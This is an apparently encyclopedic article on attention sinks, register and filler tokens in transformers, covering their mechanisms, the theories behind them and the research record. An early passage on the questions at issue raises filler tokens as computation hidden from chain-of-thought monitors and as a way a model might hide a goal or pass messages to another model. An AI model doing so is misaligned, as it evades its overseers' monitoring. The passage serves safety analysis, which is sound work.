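# Attention sinks, registers and filler tokens as hidden channels and security weaknesses

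## What are attention sinks, register tokens and filler tokens?

Attention sinks, register tokens and filler tokens are tokens in a transformer's input that have little or no meaning but still affect how the model works. The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models and many image models. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its content warrants; the most common is the marker at the start of a text. A register token is a blank token that designers add to the input to give the model working space. A filler token is padding, such as a dot or a counting number, between a question and its answer.

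Engineers came across these tokens while trying to make models run longer or produce cleaner image features. They are a concern for AI safety because people who check on a model tend to read what it writes or look at where its attention goes, and a token that looks empty can mislead them either way.

### How attention works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Many models put a fixed marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, before the text. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for each token's vector and adds it to that vector. Researchers call the running total at each position the residual stream, and its value at a given layer the token's hidden state.

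*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the layout of Meta's Llama models, which many other open models follow. Every layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Information about one token can therefore reach another only through attention.

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. From the hidden state at each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It scores token $j$ for token $i$ by multiplying $i$'s query with $j$'s key, which gives a high number when the two point the same way. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares:

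$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s attention in this head that goes to token $j$. Token $j$ contributes its value vector $v_j$, scaled by that weight, to the head's output $o_i$. A learned matrix maps the output to the residual stream's dimension, and the model adds the result to the stream.

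The shares add up to one whatever the scores are, so a head cannot attend to nothing. The sums stop at $i$ because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every later token can therefore attend to the first one. The mask also keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens fixed as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache and reuses them for each new token.

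Suppose, for example, that a head at the fourth token of a text attends to a sink in first place and three content tokens, including the current one. After the division by $\sqrt{d}$, the content tokens each score 0 and the sink scores 4. Since $e^0 = 1$ and $e^4 \approx 54.6$, the total is 57.6, so the sink takes 94.8% of the weight and each content token takes 1.7%. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head writes only about 5% of the average of the three content values. Without the sink, each content token would get a third of the weight and the head would write the whole average, about nineteen times as much.

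If one of the content tokens is instead what this head responds to, with a score of 8, it takes 98% of the weight and the sink drops to 2%. The head then writes that token's value at nearly full strength. So the head attends to the sink by default, unless a content token matches well.

Trained models contain heads like this. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, examined one in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. It attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to BOS the rest of the time. The BOS token had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, also found very short value vectors at the first token, although the hidden state there is far larger than elsewhere. It is larger because of massive activations,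 a few entries many times larger than the rest. The model rescales hidden states before it computes keys and values, so a huge hidden state can still produce a tiny value vector.

If such a head writes almost nothing, deleting it should make almost no difference. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* by removing one head at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and rerunning MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing a head that attends heavily to BOS left scores close to the baseline, while removing some of the other heads lowered accuracy. Removing one head out of a thousand is a mild test, though, and the small contributions of many heads evidently add up. When Sok and colleagues pruned Llama-3.1-8B at a ratio of 25% using the same ranking, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks slipped from 67% to 63%, but perplexity, which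 measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

### Where each kind comes from

Attention sinks form during training without being deliberately designed. In a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained from scratch, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Their strength depends partly on chance. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes three training runs of one architecture with the same data and schedule. Two of the finished models put 45.5% and 40.5% of their attention on the first position, and the third put 8.9% there.

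The sink is usually the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, or the first token in a model without one. Punctuation can also act as a sink. According to *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Llama 2 7B tends to have two sinks in ordinary prose, BOS and the first delimiter, while Llama 3.1 8B has only BOS.

Register tokens are a few extra vectors that a designer deliberately adds to the input. Their starting values are learned in training and are the same for every input. The model can read from them and write to them like any other token, but it discards them at the output, so users never see them.

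Filler tokens are visible in the transcript, where a user types them after a question or the model writes them before its answer. The computation at their positions is hidden from the reader. Each filler token, such as a dot, has its own residual stream that passes through every layer and leaves keys and values in the KV cache, which the answer can attend to. In principle, this gives the model extra computation to use for its answer, and some models do answer better with filler tokens than without them. A pause token is a filler token that the model was trained to use.

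### How researchers found them

The first detailed account was of BERT, an early transformer that reads a passage in both directions and so has no causal mask. Its input starts with a marker, [CLS], and has a separator, [SEP], at the end of each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) fed it 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long, and recorded the attention weights of all 144 heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to [SEP], compared with about one sixty-fourth if attention had been spread evenly. Heads in the early layers attended heavily to [CLS] instead, and heads in the deepest layers to full stops and commas.

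Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to [SEP] is a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. They doubted that [SEP] collects a summary of the passage for other heads to read. To build a summary, heads would have to attend broadly from [SEP] over the passage, but more than 90% of their attention from [SEP] stayed on the [SEP] tokens. Heads with a specific function also attended to [SEP] when that function did not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Finally, they measured how much slightly changing each attention weight would change BERT's predictions. From layer 5 on, the effect for [SEP] was very small.

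That last measurement covers only slight changes. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) shows what happens when a model loses its sink altogether. The researchers wanted chatbots to handle conversations of any length in a fixed amount of memory. The obvious method is a sliding window, which keeps the keys and values of the most recent tokens in the KV cache and drops the oldest. It failed as soon as the first few tokens were dropped. On a 65,000-token book, Llama-2-13B with a window of 1,024 recent tokens had a perplexity of 5,158, which means it was producing gibberish. Keeping the first four tokens and 1,020 recent ones brought the perplexity down to 5.40.

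The content of those four tokens hardly mattered, since Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks and still got a perplexity of 5.60. Their explanation follows from the softmax formula. Dropping a sink removes most of the sum in the denominator, so every other weight rises sharply. In the example above, each content token would jump from 1.7% to 33%, and a head whose output had been close to zero would suddenly produce a large one.

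Removing the initial tokens hurt some models far more than others. Llama-2-7B's perplexity rose from 9.6 with four initial tokens to 3,360 without them, while Falcon-7B's rose only from 12.1 to 17.9. Xiao and colleagues' remedy, StreamingLLM, permanently keeps the first four tokens in the cache and slides the window over the rest. It kept models stable over four million tokens, but it does not extend their memory, since tokens that leave the window are still lost.

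Xiao later explained in MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* (August 2025) that the name comes from graph theory, where a sink is a node with arrows going in and none coming out. By then, OpenAI had built a sink into its open-weight gpt-oss models. It is a single trainable number per head that is included in the softmax sum but corresponds to no token, so a head can attend to nothing. A built-in sink does not always replace the natural one. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested one and found that the first token still drew substantial attention in several heads. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports the same of DeepSeek-V4.

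Registers came from work on image models in September 2023, the same month as StreamingLLM. A vision transformer divides a picture into square patches and treats each as a token. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied DINOv2, a Meta model whose attention maps showed bright spots in empty sky and blank walls. The patches behind these spots made up about 2% of the tokens, and their output vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches looked almost the same as their neighbours. The long vectors appeared only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of the six model sizes.

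Darcet and colleagues concluded that a large model learns to identify patches it doesn't need and reuses them to store information about the whole picture. If so, giving the model somewhere else to store that information might stop it from using the patches. They added register tokens for this purpose and retrained, and the oversized patches disappeared. (The Memory Transformer, a 2020 language model, had used similar tokens for translation.) Registers made it much easier to find objects from DINOv2's features, raising the score on one standard image set from 35.3 to 55.4. For another model, OpenCLIP, the same score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1. Registers have since become common. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four by default.

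People often mention these similar-looking discoveries together, but their findings differ. Clark and colleagues looked for stored information in [SEP] and concluded that it probably held none, while Darcet and colleagues found stored information in the background patches. Some tokens absorb attention and pass on almost nothing, while others that look just as empty hold information about the input. Most of what follows depends on telling these two kinds of token apart, which can't be done from attention weight alone.

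### How common sinks are

Most researchers use a criterion from Gu and colleagues. For a text of $T$ tokens, take the average weight that a head gives token $k$ over all the positions from which $k$ is visible:

$$\bar{\alpha}_k = \frac{1}{T-k+1}\sum_{i=k}^{T}\alpha_{ik}$$

The head has a sink at $k$ if this average exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, usually 0.3. A model's sink rate is the percentage of its heads, across all layers, that have a sink at $k$. The rates below are for the first token. Those from *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) include a comparison with and without BOS.

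| Model | Threshold | Sink rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.3 | 99% | Gu and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 | 94% | Peng and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8 | 46% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8 | 73% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.8 | 78% | Barbero and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, with BOS | 0.3 | 87% | Peng and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, without BOS | 0.3 | 2% | Peng and colleagues |

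Sinks are clearly widespread in these models, and in a typical prompt to the 405B model almost 80% of all attention goes to BOS. The exact percentages are less reliable, because Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose the threshold, and the two rows for Llama 3.1 8B show how much that choice can change the result. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) warn in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* that text length also matters. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a 16-token text gives the first token an average attention weight of 0.21, because the early positions have few other tokens to attend to. Over 64 tokens the average is 0.07.

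More fundamentally, the criterion measures only attention. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, argues that a sink must carry little information as well as receive high attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* suggests a practical way to check for both, by looking for a high attention weight together with a short value vector. The published sink rates do not include that check.

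Newer models still have sinks, but in less regular patterns. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) looked for the layer at which at least half of the heads pass the 0.3 threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, that was the first layer they measured. In Qwen3-8B, it was mainly layer 3 or layer 7, depending on the prompt. In Qwen3.6-27B, sink-like states can appear, vanish and return in later layers.

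Attention sinks vary in strength outside pure language models. Seven of the ten vision-language models in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) have sinks among their image tokens. At the layer where the effect peaks, these sinks take between a quarter and four fifths of the attention within the image. In the other three models, the share is at most 12%. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) covers three text-to-image models, in which a single position dominates only about 3% to 5% of the heads.

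### The questions at issue

One worry is hidden computation, which affects the answer but leaves no readable trace in the output text. Developers who use chain-of-thought monitoring read a model's written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, but a row of dots gives them nothing to read. The questions are whether a model does useful computation at those dots, and whether it could use such tokens to hide a goal or pass a message to another model.

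Attackers are also a concern. Xiao and colleagues ruined a model's output by removing a few tokens from its cache, but only someone running the model can do that. It is less clear what an attacker who can only write the prompt could achieve by adding or imitating the tokens that so many attention heads rely on.

People may learn little from attention maps, which display attention weights, about why a model answered as it did, because a head can give one token a weight of 95% and do next to nothing. These maps are still often taken as showing what a model looked at. Clark and colleagues called attention "naturally interpretable" in the same paper in which they found that half of BERT's attention went to a separator token.

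## Why do models attend so heavily to tokens that mean nothing?

Researchers have three main explanations for attention sinks. In the no-op theory, softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so when the head has nothing to contribute, it attends to a token that has no effect. The key-bias theory treats the sink's key as a learned constant that gives the sink a high score whatever the query. The over-mixing theory holds that sinks slow the spread of information between tokens, which keeps the tokens' hidden states from becoming too alike. Su and colleagues' survey lists several other theories, but most of the experiments concern these three.

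### A head with nothing to do

Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that for one kind of task a softmax model must form a sink. The task imitates heads like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which act on a trigger and otherwise do nothing. Each sequence starts with BOS and contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, leaving out BOS. Everywhere else it must output zero:

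$$f(x)_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{i-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{i} x_k & \text{if token } i \text{ is the trigger} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At a position before the trigger, a single layer's output must be almost zero, so each ordinary token must have either an attention weight or a value vector close to zero. The value vectors can't be close to zero, because the layer uses them to compute the average when the trigger arrives. The weights on ordinary tokens must therefore be close to zero, and since all the weights sum to one, nearly all the weight goes to BOS. Ran-Milo's theorem shows that as the model's worst error shrinks towards zero, the weight on BOS approaches one at every position except the trigger. For deeper models, the result is only that at least one layer must have a sink at one or more positions.

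Ran-Milo also proved that the sink becomes unnecessary if the weights don't have to sum to one. ReLU attention sets negative scores to zero and skips the softmax, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. A model with ReLU attention can solve the task perfectly without attending to BOS. Small models that Ran-Milo trained on the task behaved consistently with the theorems. The task is artificial, though, and the theorems don't establish how many heads in a real language model perform a similar function.

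Gu and colleagues made a similar comparison on real text, using small Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters. They replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the others. The sink rate fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, while the validation loss, a measure of prediction error, hardly changed (3.73 with softmax, 3.70 with sigmoid). When they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they added up to one, the sink rate rose to 30.2%. Since both runs used the same sigmoid function, the sum-to-one rule seems to be the cause. At 1 billion parameters, their largest size, the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with unnormalised sigmoid attention, though softmax had a slightly lower loss (3.07 against 3.10).

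Sinks appear only when training is going well. In Gu and colleagues' 20,000-step runs, they emerged early and kept growing, but they disappeared when the researchers cut the training data far below the usual 5 billion tokens. But more sinks don't always mean a better model. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, raised the sink rate from 18% to 41% and also raised the loss from 3.73 to 3.80.

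### The sink's key as a bias

The score between a query and a key depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is shorter than the others, which alone would lower its scores. But it points in nearly the same direction as the queries of later tokens, which more than makes up for its length. The key therefore acts much like a bias, a constant that a model adds regardless of the input. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) points out that the first token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at every layer depends only on which token it is. If that token is always BOS, its key is the same for every input.

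If a head needs only a bias, one that belongs to no token should work just as well. Gu and colleagues trained models with various extra parts in each head and measured where the sink appeared.

| Addition | Sink rate at the addition | Sink rate at the first token | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.1% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.8% | 0.04% | 3.72 |
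| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.3% | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.5% | 3.73 |

Every added key completely replaced the first token as the sink, even when its value was zero and it could pass on nothing. Adding a value without a key had almost no effect. Gu and colleagues then gave the added key a fixed value vector and increased the vector's length. The key's sink rate fell from 70% at length 1 to 44% at length 5 and 1.5% at length 20, where the first token became a sink again with a rate of 26%. The models thus stopped using the added key once attending to it had a large effect on the output, as the no-op theory predicts.

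The key-bias theory also implies that it hardly matters which token serves as the sink, as long as it is reliably available. Gu and colleagues put a fixed token in second or third place in every training text, and the sink moved there. When they replaced the first token of each text with a random one, the sink strengthened to 27%.

Barbero and colleagues found that the sink also depends on how developers pack their training data. Training software usually joins documents and cuts the result into equal chunks, so a chunk can begin mid-document. In models of about 120 million parameters trained without BOS, whatever token came first became the sink, and the sink rate was 65%. With BOS fixed at the start of every chunk, the rate was 91%, but removing BOS after training cut it to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. When attention could not cross between documents, the sink rate was 28%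 without BOS and 83% with BOS before each document.

These differences in training may explain why tests on finished models disagree. Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the sixteenth token. In Mistral-7B the sink mostly moved with BOS, with a sink rate of 64% at the new position and 17% at the old one. Llama-2-7B had sinks at both positions, with rates of 76% at the new one and 92% at the old one. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* found that the sink moved with BOS and that replacing BOS with a random uncommon token removed the sink entirely. Both BOS and the first position can apparently produce a sink, and how much each contributes varies by model.

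### Keeping tokens distinct

After many layers of averaging value vectors, the tokens' hidden states can become so similar that the model can no longer distinguish them. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this averaging to stirring dollops of paint until only one colour is left. Softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so every head mixes the tokens at least a little.

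Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow this down. They measured mixing by how much token $j$'s hidden state after the last layer, $L$, would change if token $i$'s starting vector changed slightly, and proved an upper limit:

$$\left\| \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\| \le C^L \sum_{\text{routes } i \to j} \bar{\alpha}^{(1)}\, \bar{\alpha}^{(2)} \cdots \bar{\alpha}^{(L)}$$

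The constant $C$ limits how much any one layer can magnify a change. The sum covers every route information can take from $i$ to $j$, with one step per layer. Each $\bar{\alpha}$ combines all the heads' attention weights for one step, plus a term for the residual stream, which carries each token's own state forward. If each layer has one head and 95% of its attention goes to the sink, a route that moves between content tokens twice has a weight of at most 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

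The formula only caps the change, so Barbero and colleagues also measured it in Gemma 7B. They changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how much the other tokens' hidden states moved. The change spread much further without BOS. But their own packing experiment shows that removing BOS can ruin a model that has always had it. If Gemma 7B depends on BOS in the same way, some of the extra spread may come from that damage.

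Larger models and longer texts give information more routes, so the theory predicts stronger sinks in both. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of 128 to 2,048 tokens, using the same total amount of data for each model. The models trained on 128-token texts had almost no sinks, and sinks were far more common in those trained on longer texts, although all reached similar losses. Sink rates also rise with depth across the Llama 3.1 models, which have 32, 80 and 126 layers, but the larger models also have more heads per layer, so depth may not be the reason. Gu and colleagues compared model sizes in five families, using a looser threshold for sinks, and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, had sinks.

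### Where the theories disagree

The no-op and key-bias theories are compatible, because the first describes what a sink does for a head and the second describes how the sink gets its high score. The over-mixing theory is compatible with both, because a head that writes nothing doesn't mix information between tokens. Thousands of idle heads would slow down mixing even if that isn't why training produced them.

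The theories make different predictions about context length. If sinks exist to limit mixing, models trained on long contexts should have the most. Sun and colleagues tested this by training 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Raising the maximum context from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink rate only from 42% to 46%. They then kept the maximum at 4,096 but trained models to predict only tokens that had a long stretch of text before them. The sink rate fell to 13% when prediction started at position 1,024, and to 1.2% when it started at position 2,048.

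Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads that handle nearby words, by letting them ignore distant text when it isn't useful. Their flat result may not contradict Barbero and colleagues, who used far smaller models. The only length at which those models had almost no sinks was 128 tokens, which Sun and colleagues did not try. The collapse under long-context training is harder to reconcile with the over-mixing theory, because the models trained that way had just as much text to mix.

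Sun and colleagues also tested whether a sink does more than supply a constant. They gave each head a gate, a multiplier that can reduce its output. When the gate depended on the current hidden state, the sink rate fell from 46% to 6% and perplexity stayed at 10.1. With a learned gate that was the same for every input, the rate was still 41%. Sinks therefore seem to work as switches that respond to the text, as in the no-op theory. The sink's key can still be constant, because queries differ in how closely they match it.

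All of this assumes that the sink passes on almost nothing. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), which studies vision transformers, describes an alternative called broadcast. In a broadcast, the sink has a substantial value vector and sends the same update to every token that attends to it. Gu and colleagues' models did equally well whether the sink's value was learned or set to zero, which suggests that small language models don't need a broadcast.

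### How a token becomes a sink

The best-studied example is Llama 2 7B, where two groups have traced how the sink forms. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) start with the causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, so it receives its own value vector unchanged, while every later token receives an average of several value vectors. Averaging reduces variance, since the mean of $n$ independent vectors, each with variance $\sigma^2$, has variance $\sigma^2/n$. When Li and colleagues fed the model random tokens, the output of this step varied much more at the first position than at later ones.

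The feed-forward block in the second layer turns this difference into a massive activation. One of its neurons, number 7890, responds strongly to the first token and hardly at all to the others. It writes almost entirely to a few entries of the hidden state, including entry 2533. Sun and colleagues showed that the block's output at such an entry $k$ is roughly

$$F_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot \tilde{h})^2,$$

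where $\tilde{h}$ is the token's rescaled hidden state, $s$ is a fixed trigger direction and $\lambda$ is a very large number. Because of the square, a token that points twice as far in the trigger direction gets four times the output. More than 99% of the words and word parts in the model's vocabulary set off this response when they come first in a text, but they rarely do so elsewhere.

The massive activations then stay in the residual stream. Later blocks add amounts that are typically a hundred to a thousand times smaller, until a feed-forward block in the second-to-last layer cancels them out. In between, each layer rescales the hidden state before computing keys and values:

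$$\tilde{h} = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

In this formula, $d$ is the number of entries in the hidden state, which is 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Suppose one entry is 1,000 and all the others are 1. After rescaling, the large entry is about 64 and the others are about 0.06. In an ordinary token whose entries are all 1, rescaling would leave them at 1. By shrinking the other entries so much, rescaling makes the vectors of different tokens with massive activations almost identical.

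The key matrix turns this nearly constant vector into a nearly constant key. In heads with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to that key than to the keys of other tokens, so its attention score is high for almost every query. Li and colleagues found that attention to the first token jumps in the layer right after the massive activation appears.

If this account is right, isolating a later token should turn it into a sink too. Li and colleagues blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, and it became a sink. Kiya and colleagues did the same at position 16 in five models. The sink rate rose from under 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B. Full stops and line breaks may become sinks in a similar way. Sun and colleagues found that these tokens attend heavily to themselves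 in the early layers, which isolates them from the rest of the text.

The two groups explain the effect of isolation slightly differently. Li and colleagues attribute it to variance, because moving a token's attention output further from the average turned the token into a sink, while only making the output longer did not. Kiya and colleagues attribute it to the token receiving a value vector that hasn't been mixed with different ones. In their tests on Llama-3.2-3B, a text consisting of a single repeated token produced massive activations at every position, because averaging identical vectors leaves them unchanged. Repeated words can create false sinks for the same reason. The repeated-token results were weaker and less consistent in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B.

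Researchers also disagree over whether sinks need massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that massive activations, not softmax, cause sinks. In its experiments, removing sinks completely made models worse, while weakening them moderately helped. The paper presents this as evidence that sinks carry useful signals, but removing them would also make a model worse if they served as an off switch for attention heads.

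Sun and colleagues' training experiments are evidence against the idea that attention sinks strictly depend on very large activations. In their standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink rate was 46%. Rescaling each block's output as well as its input cut the largest activation to 520 but left the sink rate at 45%. Replacing the rescaling with a function that treats each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153, and the sink rate rose to 61%. All three models had a perplexity of about 10.

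A sink can also form before the massive activations appear. Yang and Song found that 10 of 50 prompts in Qwen3-8B formed a sink at layer 3, although activations jumped abruptly at layer 6 for all of them. Massive activations are therefore a common way to build a sink, but not the only one. They also found a broader change in the hidden states two to three layers before a sink forms. Imposing this kind of change weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in gpt-oss.

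### A different circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a complete circuit. It traces the sink in the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to three parts that work together. GPT-2 marks each position in the text by adding a different learned vector to the token there. The first layer's feed-forward block transforms the first position's vector into one with three massive entries.

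Each head in GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector, the query bias $b_Q$, to all its queries. This gives every score a part that depends only on the token receiving attention:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

Here $x_j$ is the hidden state of token $j$ and $W_K$ is the key matrix. The key matrix lines up the three massive entries with the query bias, so $\Delta_1$ is very large and every token gives the first position a high score.

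Ran-Milo and colleagues disabled or swapped each part while the model processed 300 passages of ordinary text, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention to the first position in layers 4 to 11.

| Change | Attention to first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Query bias set to zero | 0.251 |
| First position vector replaced with the second | 0.017 |
| Transformed position vectors swapped between places 1 and 2 | 0.035 |
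| Untransformed position vectors swapped at the same point | 0.557 |
| First token's own vector set to zero | 0.561 |
| All feed-forward blocks skipped | 0.283 |
| Key weights for the three massive entries set to zero | 0.367 |
| Key weights for three random entries set to zero | 0.563 |

The position vector matters most, and the identity of the first token hardly matters. Some attention to the first position remains after most of these changes, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

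The details don't apply to other models. Many models without a query bias still have sinks. Gu and colleagues trained a model without position information, and it had a sink rate of 20%. In a model where Sun and colleagues replaced every feed-forward block with attention, the rate was 74%. Most newer models encode position by rotating queries and keys instead of adding a vector. When Kiya and colleagues gave the first token's key in Llama-2-7B the rotation of a random later position, the sink rate stayed at 93%.

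Attention sinks form in the same order in GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. An early layer distinguishes the first token from the rest, a feed-forward block gives its vector a few extremely large entries, and later attention heads turn those entries into a key that nearly every query matches. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that training produces a sink from whatever components are available, so a fix that disables one component may work in one model but fail in another.

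### Sinks that form later

The sinks described so far form in early layers and usually last through most of the network. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found secondary sinks that form in the middle layers, at almost any position in the text. These are mostly tokens with little meaning. They attract less attention than BOS and last for between 2 and 22 layers. In one reasoning trace from DeepSeek-14B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek retrained, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary until layer 22. Their hidden states then became very large and their keys and values shrank, as happens with BOS.

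The feed-forward block in layer 22 turns some tokens other than BOS into attention sinks. Wong and colleagues traced 75 of these tokens through the block and found that their vectors had little in common with BOS going in but pointed in almost exactly the same direction as BOS coming out. Tokens with longer output vectors received more attention and remained sinks for more layers. Earlier layers seem to select the tokens, because by layer 19 the future sinks already formed a separate cluster from other tokens with little meaning, but it is unclear how the selection works. An unmixed value vector can create a sink artificially, but Kiya and colleagues leave open whether it also explains sinks that form naturally in mid-text.

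Wong and colleagues searched 11 model families and found secondary sinks only in Qwen models and models built on them. They found none in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. But they searched only for tokens whose hidden states point in nearly the same direction as BOS, so they would have missed a sink that pointed elsewhere. An earlier theory linked extra sinks to slower rotation in the position encoding, but CodeLlama showed no secondary sinks despite its slow rotation.

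Training on mathematics appears to strengthen secondary sinks, which were weak or absent in the small Qwen2 models and much clearer in the versions with extra mathematical training. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning, though they did not test whether a model reasons worse without them. They also noticed that attention to BOS is lowest in the middle layers, where secondary sinks start to appear. The new sinks may be making up for the weaker BOS sink, but the overlap alone isn't enough to tell whether one change causes the other.

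## Can a sink or register token store information about the input?

Whether a sink or register token can store information about the input depends mainly on what the token can attend to. BOS, at the start of an ordinary language model's input, can attend only to itself, so it can't store anything about the text that follows. A full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, and a register in a vision transformer can attend to the whole picture, so either could hold a summary. Showing that the model uses this information is harder than reading it out of the token.

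### Why BOS can't store anything

Because BOS can attend only to itself, every head's output at the first position is BOS's own value vector. The feed-forward block brings in nothing from other positions either. Each layer computes the new hidden state at the first position from the old one alone:

$$h_1^{(\ell)} = g_\ell\big(h_1^{(\ell-1)}\big), \qquad h_1^{(0)} = e_{\text{BOS}}$$

Here $e_{\text{BOS}}$ is the starting vector of BOS, and $g_\ell$ is the function that layer $\ell$ applies at this position, which depends only on the model's weights. BOS always comes first, so its position information is also the same for every prompt. The hidden state at BOS is therefore identical across prompts at every layer, as are the keys and values computed from it, so the BOS entry in the KV cache holds no information about the prompt.

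*BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the first token's hidden state varies in two vision-language models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Across 500 questions about images, the state hardly varied in either model, as measured by its distance from its average relative to the length of that average.

What does vary is how much attention BOS gets. Splitting a head's output into the part from BOS and the part from all other tokens gives

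$$o_i = \alpha_{i1}\, v_{\text{BOS}} + \sum_{j=2}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

The vector $v_{\text{BOS}}$ is constant, but its weight $\alpha_{i1}$ depends on token $i$'s query and on how well the other keys match that query. This weight determines how much of the other tokens' content the head writes. It can therefore reveal something about the input, but that information comes from token $i$ and the other keys, and BOS doesn't store it.

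The same reasoning applies to a fixed prefix of several tokens. Under a causal mask, the hidden state at any position depends only on the tokens up to that position. If a developer puts the same instructions before every user's message, the model computes the same keys and values for those instructions whatever the user writes. A register token at the start of a causal language model's input would also be a constant. It could still have a large effect on the model's behavior, but it couldn't record anything about a particular prompt.

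### Where the argument stops applying

The derivation requires a causal mask and a fixed first token. If either is missing, or if a token comes later in the sequence, the token's state can depend on the input.

| Token | What its state can depend on |
|---|---|
| BOS in a causal language model | Nothing in the prompt |
| First token of a prompt without BOS | Which token it is |
| Full stop or other later sink in a causal model | All the text up to that point |
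| [CLS] or [SEP] in BERT | The whole passage |
| Patch or register in a vision transformer | The whole picture |

The sink in the second row can store very little. In a model without BOS, the first token could be almost anything, because a training sequence can begin with any token in a document, as Gu and colleagues note. But one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, and no information about the rest of the prompt. Most of those bits don't reach other tokens, because massive activations make the vectors of different sink tokens nearly identical after rescaling.

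The last three rows are the most interesting, but they describe only what a token could hold, and a token may not use that capacity. BERT's [SEP] can see the whole passage, but Clark and colleagues found that in most heads it attends only to [SEP] tokens, so it has little opportunity to collect a summary.

### Catch, tag, release

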